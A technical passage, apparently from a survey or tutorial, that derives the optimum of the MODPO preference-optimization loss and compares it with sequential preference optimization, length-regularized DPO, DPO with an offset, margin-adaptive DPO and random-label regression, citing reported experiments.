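Even a small step moves the model towards A, so it can learn to favour B on this pair only if some of the labels mark B as preferred.

Suppose the dataset contains 100 labels for the pair, 73 for A and 27 for B, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Each label for A raises $h$ with a weight of 0.05, and each label for B lowers it with a weight of 0.95 because the margin makes labels for B so unexpected. The upward steps add up to about 3.5 and the downward steps to about 25.7, so $h$ falls even though most labels favor A.

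If annotators prefer A with probability $p$, the average derivative is proportional to $\sigma(z) - p$, the slope from the derivation. $h$ therefore stops falling at the optimum, $h = -1$. There, each label for A has a weight of 0.27 and each label for B a weight of 0.73, so 73 labels for A balance 27 for B.

At $h = 0$, $\sigma(z) - p$ is positive exactly when the weighted sum of rewards favours B. MODPO's first average step on a pair therefore favours the response with the higher weighted sum, while DPO's favours the response that most annotators prefer. In the example, MODPO's first average step would favour A only if more than 95% of annotators preferred A.

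Zhou and colleagues suggest using random labels for datasets without preferences, which illustrates the same mechanism clearly. With $p = 0.5$ the labels contain no information, and they describe the reward in the margin as "the only steering force". The reward steers training because a label for the lower-reward response gets a small step weight and a label for the higher-reward response gets a large one. They trained models this way on three rewards for long-form question answering and reported a better front than MORLHF's. This is good evidence that unequal step weights are enough to steer a real network.

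It also matters how nearly unanimous the annotators are. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express DPO's optimum through the share of raters who prefer each response. The corresponding formula for MODPO follows from $\beta h = w_k\Delta r_k + w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{w_k/\beta}\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}}{\beta}\Big)$$

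Here $p$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y_w$. For A against B, the labels multiply the odds by 1.65 and harmlessness multiplies them by 0.22, so the odds fall to 0.37. If 99% of annotators preferred A, the label factor would be about 10 and the odds would be 2.2 to 1 in favour of A. If all annotators preferred A, the label factor would be infinite, and no finite auxiliary reward could offset it.

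### One label per pair

Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that the vast majority of preference datasets either used a single rater or released only the aggregated preference, leaving one label per pair. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* also gets one label per objective for each pair, by comparing the scores in its datasets and dropping ties.

Chen and colleagues point out that a single label for A doesn't mean every annotator would choose A. However, the loss on that pair is the same as if they all would. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports a related claim from the work that introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, that DPO overfits deterministic or nearly deterministic preferences at the expense of the KL constraint. In MODPO, this overfitting would also come at the expense of the auxiliary rewards.

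If a pair is labeled once, with A preferred, every step on that pair raises $h$. Only steps on other pairs can lower it, and they can do so because all pairs share the network's parameters.

Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with one response that scores like A and one that scores like B. Annotators label each pair once, and 73 labels favour the A-like response. If the network couldn't tell the prompts apart, $h$ would be the same for all of them, and training would take it to −1 as before. If it memorized each prompt separately, training would raise $h$ on 73 pairs and lower it on the other 27, and the margin would never reverse a label.

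A real network presumably does some of both. In a simple model of this, each pair's $h$ is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that pair, all starting at zero. Under plain gradient descent, the shared part changes much faster because all 100 pairs move it, while only one pair moves each specific part. According to the model's equations, $h$ falls to about −1 on all the pairs almost immediately. On the 73 pairs with labels for A, it then climbs back slowly, taking more than fifty times as long to pass zero as it took to fall.

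The order of events is more reliable than the factor of fifty. Adam rescales each parameter's steps separately, which would speed up the specific parts, and real networks don't divide neatly into shared and specific parts. Still, the model suggests that MODPO gets its intended result by learning what similar pairs have in common, then loses it by memorizing individual labels.

Combining several labels into one also changes the balance between the objectives. If five annotators vote on A against B and each prefers A with probability 0.73, the majority prefers A about 88% of the time. Under the loss, this rate corresponds to a helpfulness difference of 1.95 instead of 1. Even with many similar pairs, $h$ would settle near −0.5 instead of −1, as if helpfulness had nearly twice its intended influence. Releasing the individual votes would avoid this.

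Another option is to treat labels as uncertain. If the developer assumes that each label is 90% reliable, the loss on a pair labelled for A is lowest at $z = \log 9$, or about 2.2. In the example this means $h = -0.4$, so a single label for A no longer prevents the model from moving towards B. However, this method assumes that every label is equally reliable. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes a more flexible approach for reward models, which also uses the model to adjust the data in each epoch. It traces overfitting in reward models to pairs with few comparisons, where the usual loss drives the estimated reward difference to plus or minus infinity.

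Even a successful reversal of $h$ may not change which response is more likely, because $h$ measures the change from the reference model. If the reference model makes A a thousand times as likely as B, then $h = -1$ still leaves A about 370 times as likely. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely changes the order of two responses. A DPO-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 gave the preferred response the higher probability on only 42% of test pairs, while perfect optimization would have achieved a median of 99% over the values of $\beta$ they considered. Part of the shortfall arises because longer responses have lower total probabilities, but correcting for length raised the figure to only 53%. They studied DPO and RLHF rather than MODPO, but MODPO also starts from a reference model's ranking and often has to reverse it.

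### Long training on labels that the model can fit

The loss has no minimum for a pair labelled only once, or for a whole dataset if the model can fit every label. The margin is fixed, so $z$ can grow only if $h$ grows, on both conflict and agreement pairs.

For simple models, gradient descent provably follows this path. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models trained with logistic loss on data that such models can fit perfectly. They proved that, with a small enough learning rate and from any starting point, every example's output goes to infinity in the direction of its label. The model's parameters approach the maximum-margin direction, which separates the labels by the widest gap. "Margin" here means the distance between examples and a decision boundary, not MODPO's reward term. Nacson, Lee and colleagues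 (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result on direction to linear networks of any depth.

Neither proof covers a different fixed offset for each example, but the argument that outputs grow without bound carries over. It relies on the loss always decreasing as the output increases, and subtracting a constant from the output doesn't change that. When $z$ is large, the step weight is approximately

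$$\sigma(-z) \approx e^{m}\, e^{-\beta h/w_k}$$

so the margin has the same effect as repeating the pair $e^m$ times in the dataset. A margin of −3 makes the pair count as one twentieth of a pair. This slows the growth of $h$ but can't stop it.

The delay is easiest to see when each pair has its own independent $h$, which gradient descent adjusts directly. With $\beta = 1$ and equal weights, the example's conflict and agreement pairs develop as follows, where training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

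| Training time | $h$, conflict pair | $h$, agreement pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 5.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.10 | 9.10 |

The gap settles at 3 while both values of $h$ keep rising. A gap like this eventually stops mattering for a classifier that only has to choose between two labels, but it still matters somewhat for a language model, because a difference of 3 in $h$ is a factor of 20 in the odds between two responses. However, the model has moved towards the labelled response on both pairs, even though the optimum for the conflict pair was $h = -1$.

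*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) studied offsets of this kind in classification with some classes much rarer than others, where the loss adds a fixed offset for each class to help the rare ones. It proved that for linear models on data whose labels can be fit perfectly, these offsets have no effect on the final direction. Only multiplying the output by a different factor for each class changes it. MODPO's multiplier, $\beta/w_k$, is the same for every pair, so it can't treat conflict pairs differently from agreement pairs.

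However, Kini and colleagues also found that offsets matter early in training, and their experiments with deep networks suggest that the early effect can last. On a version of the image dataset CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest, offsets raised accuracy on a balanced validation set from 71.9% to 80.8%, and multipliers raised it to 79.6%. They tuned both methods on that validation set, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. On a dataset of bird photographs, after 300 epochs, offsets improved accuracy on the worst group only from 68.1% to 70.1%, which is within the variation between runs, while multipliers reached 75.4%. The bird result is closer to what the theory predicts. MODPO uses a separate offset for each example, which neither experiment tested.

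Language model fine-tuning usually stops long before this limit. Zhou and colleagues trained for three epochs with batches of 64, which is about 375 steps on the roughly 8,000 training pairs in their safety experiment. They also tested the model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results on a front, so the plots could include models from early in training. Soudry and colleagues showed that the remaining difference in direction from the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the difference therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, which would take training from 375 steps to about 140,000.

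The proofs don't cover large non-linear networks, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes the direction that training approaches. So the proofs don't show when a language model would start to lose the margin's effect. It is still fairly clear that training should stop early, at a point chosen by measuring the rewards of new responses. The training loss is a poor guide because it keeps falling as the model memorizes labels.

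### What the training curves show about stability

Zhou and colleagues argue that MODPO, even with its margin and weighting, is about as stable to train as DPO, because both losses solve the same binary classification problem. In support, they plot training accuracy for the two losses on the same preference data, and the accuracies are similar.

They don't specify what counts as a correct prediction, and there are two natural choices. A pair could count as correct when $z$ is positive, which means the model predicts the annotators' choice after accounting for the margin. It could also count as correct when $h$ is positive, which means training has moved the model towards the preferred response. In the A/B/C example, with equal numbers of all three comparisons, MODPO's optimum has an accuracy of 78% by the first definition and 37% by the second. DPO's optimum on the same labels has an accuracy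 of 78% by both.

If the curves use $z$, the derivation predicts similar accuracies, because both methods should fit the annotators' choices equally well. If they use $h$, similar accuracies could mean that the two objectives rarely conflicted in the data, or that the margin had little effect. In either case, accuracy is weak evidence of stability because it depends only on the sign of each prediction, so a run with large swings in the size of $z$ could have a smooth accuracy curve. Gradient norms, or the spread in results between random seeds, would be better evidence.

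The claim that training dynamics hardly differ is also doubtful at low weights. The second derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ is

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\Big)^2\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$$

At the same $\beta$ and $z$, this is 4 times as large as in DPO when $w_k = 0.5$, and 100 times as large when $w_k = 0.1$. For plain gradient descent near the optimum, the largest stable learning rate shrinks by the same factor. Adam doesn't have this exact limit, but a given change in $h$ still moves the logit ten times as far as in DPO when $w_k = 0.1$. Zhou and colleagues list a single learning rate, $5\times10^{-4}$, and their models produced good fronts with weights as low as 0.1. This suggests that training remained usable, and is better evidence of it than the accuracy curves, but it doesn't rule out larger fluctuations during training.

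## Other losses that subtract a reward difference

Several other losses, including ODPO, also add a term to DPO's difference in implicit rewards. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses a single formula for ODPO and SimPO. Both subtract a target margin from the difference between the two responses' rewards, though SimPO defines those rewards without a reference model. MODPO also fits the formula, but it trains towards a different model because its margin measures something else.

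For any margin $m$, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h - m)$$

MODPO has this form with $\beta/w_k$ in place of $\beta$. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward difference $\Delta r$, and that $m$ changes sign when the two responses swap places. The average loss is then lowest when $\beta h - m = \Delta r$, as in the derivation of MODPO, so

$$\beta h = \Delta r + m$$

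Subtracting a reward difference inside the loss therefore adds it to what the trained model maximizes.

A constant margin, subtracted from the preferred response's lead on every pair, doesn't meet the condition on the sign. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, a constant margin of 1 moves the optimum from $\beta h = 1$ to about 1.65. If they split evenly, the optimum stays at zero. A constant margin exaggerates the annotators' preferences but doesn't favor either response independently of them, so it can't represent a second objective.

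### Sequential preference optimization

Lou and colleagues train on one objective after another, in a method they call sequential preference optimization (SPO). The first round is ordinary DPO and turns the original model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second round starts from $\pi_1$, uses it as the reference model, and trains on the labels of the second objective with the logit

$$z = \beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1$$

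Here $\phi_i$ is the difference in log-ratios between $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i-1}$, so $\beta\phi_1$ is the first round's implicit reward difference. Lou and colleagues derive the loss by maximizing the second reward while keeping the first above a threshold, and $\alpha$ is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint.

With $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the two rewards, the optimum of the second round is $\beta\phi_2 = \Delta R_2 + \alpha\Delta R_1$. This makes the first objective look minor, since Lou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. However, the formula measures change from $\pi_1$, which the first round has already trained on that objective, with $\beta\phi_1 = \Delta R_1$ at its optimum. The change from the original model is the sum of the two rounds:

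$$\beta h = \beta(\phi_1 + \phi_2) = (1+\alpha)\,\Delta R_1 + \Delta R_2$$

The weights are therefore in the ratio $1+\alpha$ to 1, or 52% and 48% at $\alpha = 0.1$. In theory, plain sequential DPO ($\alpha = 0$) already weights the two objectives equally.

The loss is also a case of MODPO's. Replacing $\phi_2$ by $h - \phi_1$ turns the logit into $\beta h - (1+\alpha)\beta\phi_1$. This is MODPO's logit when the auxiliary reward is the first round's implicit reward, the weights are in the ratio $1+\alpha$ to 1, and the KL penalty has strength $\beta/(2+\alpha)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that strength is about 0.048, so two rounds can move the model further from the original than a single MODPO run with the same nominal $\beta$.

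In the A/B/C example with $\beta = 1$, a first round on harmlessness gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. A second round of plain DPO on helpfulness changes them to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. MODPO reaches the same model with equal weights and $\beta = 0.5$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 changes the optimal probabilities only slightly, to 0.07, 0.68 and 0.25.

Since $\alpha$ can't be negative, SPO never gives the first objective less weight than the second if $\beta$ is the same in both rounds. A developer who wants to give the second objective more weight can reverse the order or use a smaller $\beta$ in the second round, since the ratio of the first weight to the second is $\beta_2/\beta_1 + \alpha$. With more than two objectives and a single value of $\alpha$, each objective's weight increases by $\alpha$ for every round that follows it. For example, four rounds at $\alpha = 0.1$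 give the objectives weights of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.

Lou and colleagues analyze the gradient's step weight in the second round, $\sigma(-\beta\phi_2 + \alpha\beta\phi_1)$. As in MODPO, this weight is larger on agreement pairs and smaller on conflict pairs, which they interpret as protecting the earlier training. At the start of the second round, the protection is weak for moderate rewards. For example, a conflict pair with $\Delta R_1 = -3$ has a step weight of 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 0.5 in sequential DPO.

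Most of the first objective's influence comes instead from the starting point. For A against B in the example, sequential DPO starts its second round at $h = -3$ and rises to its optimum at $-2$. MODPO with the same loss starts from the original model, at $h = 0$, and falls to $-2$. If training stops early, the first objective therefore influences the sequential model too much and the MODPO model too little.

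#### Results against sequential and mixed DPO

Lou and colleagues tested SPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, which has 26,900 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 7B and 13B Llama 2 models for two epochs per objective. Their main experiments used a version of the dataset with added refusals, which are harmless but unhelpful, to make the objectives conflict more, and trained on helpfulness first. On the original data, they trained only the 7B model and started with harmlessness.

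GPT-4 scored each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the percentage of questions on which SPO's answer won, first for two sets of helpfulness questions and then for two sets of harmlessness questions.

| Data and model | Opponent | HH-helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-harmless | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified, 7B | Sequential DPO | 81.5 | 78.0 | 41.9 | 40.5 |
| Modified, 7B | Mixed-data DPO | 87.3 | 77.9 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
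| Modified, 13B | Sequential DPO | 81.5 | 81.5 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Modified, 13B | Mixed-data DPO | 59.9 | 59.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Original, 7B | Sequential DPO | 53.1 | 56.3 | 76.9 | 76.2 |

With the 7B model on the modified data, SPO scored lower than sequential DPO on harmlessness, the objective trained last, but higher on helpfulness by a much larger margin. This trade-off is expected of a method that protects the earlier objective. With the 13B model, SPO scored higher on both. Lou and colleagues attribute this to sequential DPO overfitting to harmlessness and giving extremely simple answers. The scoring probably contributed, because the harmlessness score averages safety with intent understanding and language quality, so a perfectly safe but curt refusal can score lower.

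The wins over mixed-data DPO are less informative because of how that baseline's two labels were merged. Harmlessness came first, and when both responses were harmless, the preferred one was chosen at random. A fairer mixture would have kept the helpfulness labels for those pairs, since following them was safe.

The gap between SPO and sequential DPO is much larger than the theory predicts, because their optima weight the objectives 52:48 and 50:50. In a separate test, Lou and colleagues trained the 7B model on helpfulness for two epochs and harmlessness for five, then asked it 200 safe questions. The sequential DPO model refused 62.5% of them after one epoch on harmlessness and 46.0% after five, while the SPO model refused none.

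One-sided labels probably explain part of this. If the harmlessness labels always favour a refusal over a harmful answer, training keeps moving the model towards refusals, and SPO's margin can only slow that movement. Even so, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 seems too small to have such a large effect. To cut the initial step weight on a conflict pair from 0.5 to 0.05, the implicit reward difference from the first round would have to be about −29. A long answer could produce a difference of that size, but it would be far larger than annotators' agreement rates justify.

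An experiment with four objectives shows a similar failure. Each objective rewarded a different special token, and Lou and colleagues trained on the four in sequence. With SPO, 50.3% of responses contained all four tokens. With sequential DPO, none did; 99.7% contained the last token, but only 10.7% contained the first. Equal weights should have preserved all four. The data probably matter as much as the loss here, because the tokens for the other objectives appeared only 10% of the time in each round, so few pairs trained the model to keep them.

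On HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings on several qualities, the differences were smaller. SPO beat sequential DPO on helpfulness (57.3%), correctness (55.3%) and coherence (57.6%), and roughly tied on verbosity (49.4%), which both methods trained last. The experiments are good evidence that the extra term protects earlier objectives in practice, but they give little support to the particular weights in the derivation, because sequential DPO ended up so far from its theoretical optimum.

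### A penalty on length

SPO's margin comes from a trained model, but a margin can also come from a rule. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, so the objective for each response is $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is its length. They note that MODPO arrives at a similar loss with a mixture of reward models.

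The sign of the extra term is easy to get wrong. Let $\Delta L = |y_w| - |y_l|$ be how much longer the preferred response is. The auxiliary reward is $-\alpha|y|$, so the margin is $m = -\alpha\Delta L$, and subtracting it gives a plus sign:

$$z = \beta h + \alpha\,\Delta L, \qquad \beta h = \Delta r - \alpha\,\Delta L \ \text{ at the optimum}$$

Training with this loss penalizes length, even though the length term raises the logit when the preferred response is longer, because a larger logit means a smaller step. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one of Park and colleagues' settings for dialogue, the step weight starts at 0.27 when the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and at 0.73 when it is 100 tokens shorter. If annotators choose the longer response 73% of the time, its reward lead of 1 exactly offsets the length penalty, and the optimum leaves the odds between the two responses the same as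 under the reference model.

Whether this separates length from quality depends on $\alpha$. If annotators reward each token by $b$ regardless of its content, their reward is quality plus $b|y|$, and the trained model maximizes quality plus $(b-\alpha)|y|$. The penalty removes the annotators' bias only when $\alpha = b$, and a larger value favors the shorter of two equally good answers. The loss can't be used to estimate $b$, so the developer has to choose $\alpha$ by looking at the model's output.

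Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on Reddit summaries. In the dialogue data, preferred answers were only slightly longer than dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, while the regularized models' answers stayed much closer in length to the reference model's. Because the penalty counts tokens, it doesn't depend on a reward model that could be wrong.

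The length penalty's effect on quality is less clear. At the same $\beta$, it slightly raised win rates judged by GPT-4 on dialogue and slightly lowered them on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also compared regularized models with unregularized models that were trained at a higher $\beta$ and gave answers of similar average length. The regularized models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, but these models had also moved further from the reference model. The comparison shows that a length penalty lets a developer lower $\beta$ without getting longer answers, but it doesn't show that the penalty improves quality at a fixed KL divergence.

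*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies a length penalty over repeated rounds of DPO, with a reward model labelling new responses in each round. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 50.5% against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0. That result reflects the whole procedure, so it doesn't measure how much the penalty contributed. Liu and Zhou also led the work on MODPO.

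### An offset for stronger preferences

DPO with an offset (ODPO) has almost the same formula as MODPO but no second objective. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, start from the fact that some preferences are stronger than others. An annotator may slightly prefer one summary to another but strongly prefer a polite answer to a toxic one, and DPO's labels look the same in both cases. ODPO subtracts an offset

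$$m = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is a score for the quality that the labels describe and $f$ is an increasing function.

In the simplest case, $f$ leaves the difference unchanged, the score equals the labelled reward, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The optimum is then

$$\beta h = (1+\alpha)\,\Delta r$$

so the offset exaggerates the single objective. DPO would reach the same optimum with $\beta$ divided by $1+\alpha$. MODPO doesn't exaggerate in this way, because its weights sum to one. If its auxiliary reward were identical to the labelled reward, the weighted sum would be $\Delta r$ at any setting of the weights.

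The experiments by Amini and colleagues don't satisfy these conditions, and the offset is more useful there. Amini and colleagues always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, so each pair has one-sided labels and the loss has no minimum. DPO would treat every such pair the same way. The offset changes how fast the model learns each pair, which preserves some information about how much better the preferred response was.

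The paper's default offset is the logarithm of the score difference, $\log d$, with $\alpha = 1$. The initial step weight is then $d/(1+d)$, which is 0.09 for a difference of 0.1, 0.5 for a difference of 1, and 0.67 for a difference of 2. The offset is negative for pairs with $d$ below 1, so the loss requires less separation than DPO for those pairs. Late in training, a log offset has the same effect as repeating each pair $d$ times, so it is better understood as a way to ignore near-ties than as a required lead. The offset also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 adds 2.3 to every offset.

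Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to produce both the preference labels and the offsets. They ran DPO and ODPO at 14 values of $\beta$ and plotted reward against KL divergence. All the points on the Pareto front came from ODPO with 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. They also trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to avoid toxic text. In that experiment, all the points on the front came from ODPO with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, but only 57% did with 10,000. ODPO's advantage on toxicity shrank with more data, which makes sense if the offset mainly adds information that a small set of labels lacks.

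The results on summaries were weaker. The offset came from human scores on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 compared ODPO with DPO on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures. ODPO's win rates were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57%. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly different from 50%.

They also tested the choice of $f$ on film reviews. A plain difference, the version closest to MODPO's margin, did better than DPO but needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach a reward that the log version reached at 0.4. Despite the logarithm's success here, MODPO's optimum requires an actual reward difference, and using a logarithm would break the weighted sum.

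*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets the margin using judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, rather than scores. The weaker preference's reward difference becomes the margin for the stronger one, and training treats this margin as fixed. As in ODPO, the margin reflects how strongly people hold a preference, not another quality of the response.

### A reward model that multiplies the loss

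A reward model can also change a DPO loss without subtracting anything. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, trains a reward model on the preference labels and then multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight:

$$-\,\frac{\sigma(c\,\Delta r)}{\sigma(\Delta r)}\,\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when the reward difference is smaller than a threshold $\tau$ and below 1 when it is larger, so that the model learns more from close pairs and less from obvious ones. If the reward model favours the dispreferred response by $\tau$ or more, $c$ is 1 instead.

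Multiplying can have the same effect on the optimum as subtracting. If a label for one response has weight $w_+$ and a label for the other has weight $w_-$, the average loss is lowest at

$$\beta h = \Delta r + \log\frac{w_+}{w_-}$$

A developer could therefore reach MODPO's optimum by using weights whose ratio is $e^m$. Rho's method has a different optimum because its reward model learns from the same labels as the policy, so the weights contain no second objective.

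For close pairs, the formula gives $\beta h = c\,\Delta r$, as Rho proves. ODPO exaggerates the reward difference in the same way, but by a factor of $1+\alpha$ instead of $c$. At $\Delta r = 1$ and $c = 3$, labels that agree with the reward model have a weight of 1.30, and labels that disagree have a weight of 0.18. The method therefore amplifies a weak preference mostly by discounting the labels against it. This may help when those labels are mistakes, but it also discounts real disagreement between annotators.

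For obvious pairs, Rho describes the target as shrinking by a factor of $c$, but the proof only shows that the target falls as $c$ falls. Because a label against an obvious preference keeps a weight of 1, the optimum is $\beta h = \Delta r + \log w$, where $w$ is the weight on the expected label. That weight is at least one half, so the target falls by at most 0.69. Even when $c$ is zero, a reward difference of 7 gives a target of about 6.3.

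Capping the weight at 1 still helps stability, because otherwise labels that contradict the reward model very strongly would get enormous weights. Rho tested this by reversing 30% of the training labels, choosing pairs with large reward differences. Gradients rose by orders of magnitude without the cap and stayed close to DPO's with it.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and used a language model as judge on 1,000 held-out pairs. Rho reports net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The method led DPO by 30.9 to 35.0 points across sampling temperatures. It led $\beta$-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, by 2.2 to 11.3 points.

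Most of the gain came from the close pairs. A version that only amplified those pairs had a net win rate of 80.0% to 83.0% against the untrained model, compared with 48.3% to 52.4% for a version that only dampened obvious pairs and 42.0% to 44.9% for DPO. This fits the algebra, in which dampening can have little effect, though the algebra assumes many labels per pair. Rho acknowledges that the evidence covers one model family and one task.

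### Random labels and regression on reward differences

The margin can also supply all the information about the reward. Zhou and colleagues sample two responses from the reference model, label one at random as preferred, and put the actual reward in the margin.

With random labels, the probability of either label is one half, so the labelled reward difference is zero. The logit is $z = \beta h - \Delta r$, where $\Delta r$ now comes entirely from the reward in the margin. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(z) = 0.5$, which means $z = 0$ and

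$$\beta h = \Delta r$$

This solves the ordinary RLHF problem for that reward. To handle several objectives, the developer puts their weighted sum in the margin. The coin tosses count as an additional objective with a weight of 1, which is not included in the weights that sum to one. If it were included, with weight $w_k$, the optimum would be $(1-w_k)\Delta r$, and the model would stay closer to the reference than intended.

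Zhou and colleagues describe this loss as a variant of two methods from 2024, REBEL by Gao and colleagues and reward model distillation by Fisch and colleagues, which train language models by regression on reward differences. Averaging the loss over the two possible labels shows the connection:

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-z) = \log\big(2\cosh(z/2)\big) \approx \log 2 + \frac{z^2}{8}$$

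The approximation holds for small $z$, so near the optimum the loss is the squared error between $\beta h$ and $\Delta r$, up to a constant and a factor of 8. For large errors, the loss grows only linearly, like $|z|/2$, so a pair with an extreme reward difference influences training less than it would under squared error, although its target is the same.

The coin tosses add noise that regression avoids. At the optimum, a squared-error loss has zero gradient on every pair. With the random-label loss, each gradient step still has weight 0.5 towards whichever response the toss labels as preferred, and the gradient is zero only on average over tosses. If each pair has a single fixed toss, a flexible model can also memorize it, as it can a real label. A simple fix is to include every pair twice, once with each response as the preferred one, which gives the averaged loss exactly without any coin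 tosses.

Zhou and colleagues' random-label experiment used three rewards, for relevance, factuality and completeness. The test was easier than three objectives might suggest because, as they point out, a model can satisfy both factuality and completeness by copying passages from the source text. They therefore replaced completeness with real preference labels in a second experiment.

Random labels make MODPO more general, but it loses one of its advantages because every objective now needs a reward model or rule, as in MORLHF. It still avoids sampling during training, but so would regression on a fixed dataset.

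| Method | Extra term in the loss | Where the term comes from | Optimum for $\beta h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Subtracts $w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}/w_k$ | Reward models or rules for other objectives | $w_k\Delta r_k + w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}$ |
| SPO, two rounds | Subtracts $\alpha\Delta R_1$ | Implicit reward of the previous round | $(1+\alpha)\Delta R_1 + \Delta R_2$, relative to the original model |
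| Length-regularized DPO | Adds $\alpha\Delta L$ | Token counts | $\Delta r - \alpha\Delta L$ |
| ODPO, plain difference | Subtracts $\alpha\Delta r$ | Scores for the labelled quality | $(1+\alpha)\Delta r$ |
| Margin-adaptive DPO | Multiplies the loss by a weight | Reward model trained on the same labels | $c\,\Delta r$ for close pairs |
| MODPO with random labels | Subtracts $\Delta r$ | Reward models or rules for all objectives | $\Delta r$ |

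## Where the auxiliary reward comes from

MODPO needs one score per response for each auxiliary objective, and the loss uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair. Almost anything that scores text can therefore supply the margin, including a reward model, a second language model or a simple rule. These sources differ in the data they need and in which responses they score reliably.

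### Explicit reward models, classifiers and rules

An explicit reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Zhou and colleagues built such models for the MORLHF baseline in their safety experiment by training a linear layer on the reference model's embeddings, with the usual loss for preference pairs. A developer can check an explicit model's accuracy on held-out pairs before using it, and can often download one instead of training it. An explicit model can also learn from ratings of single responses, though its scores are then on the raters' scale instead of in log-odds.

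For question answering, Zhou and colleagues reused three public auxiliary models instead of training new ones. These models were built from data in which annotators had marked the errors in each answer. The relevance and factuality models are classifiers that score each sub-sentence +1 if it contains no error of the type the model detects and −1 if it does. The completeness model, which was trained on comparisons, gives the whole answer one continuous score.

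The margin needs one score per answer, so the developer has to combine the scores of the sub-sentences, and the formula can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose one answer has five sub-sentences and no errors, while another has ten sub-sentences and two errors. Adding the scores gives 5 and 6, which ranks the answer with errors higher, while averaging them gives 1 and 0.6.

Coarse scores also produce ties. On a tied pair the margin is zero, and the loss is DPO's with $\beta/w_k$ in place of $\beta$.

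### The implicit reward of a second model

In the safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a model $\pi_a$ with DPO on harmlessness labels, using $\beta = \beta_a$, and took its implicit reward as the auxiliary reward. This approach requires preference pairs for the auxiliary objective, because DPO trains on them. An advantage is that $\pi_a$ also serves as the model for zero weight on the labelled objective.

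The auxiliary model $\pi_a$ belongs on the front only if $\beta_a$ equals the $\beta$ of the other runs. Otherwise, the optimum at zero weight is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_a/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta_a/\beta}$. With $\beta_a = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the differences in log-ratios at this optimum should be a fifth as large as the auxiliary model's. Zhou and colleagues plotted fronts at both values. A developer who wants both fronts could use the same auxiliary reward for each, but would need a second DPO run to get the second front's endpoint.

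Scoring a response this way requires its log-probability under two full language models, but MODPO already computes the reference model's log-probability for $h$. The extra work is therefore one pass through the auxiliary model, and the developer can store the result. An explicit reward model also takes one pass but can be much smaller. For example, the question-answering classifiers use Longformer, which is far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained with them.

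With two objectives and $\beta_a = \beta$, substituting the implicit reward into MODPO's logit gives

$$z = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - w_k\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - (1-w_k)\log\frac{\pi_a(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_a(y_l\mid x)}\Big]$$

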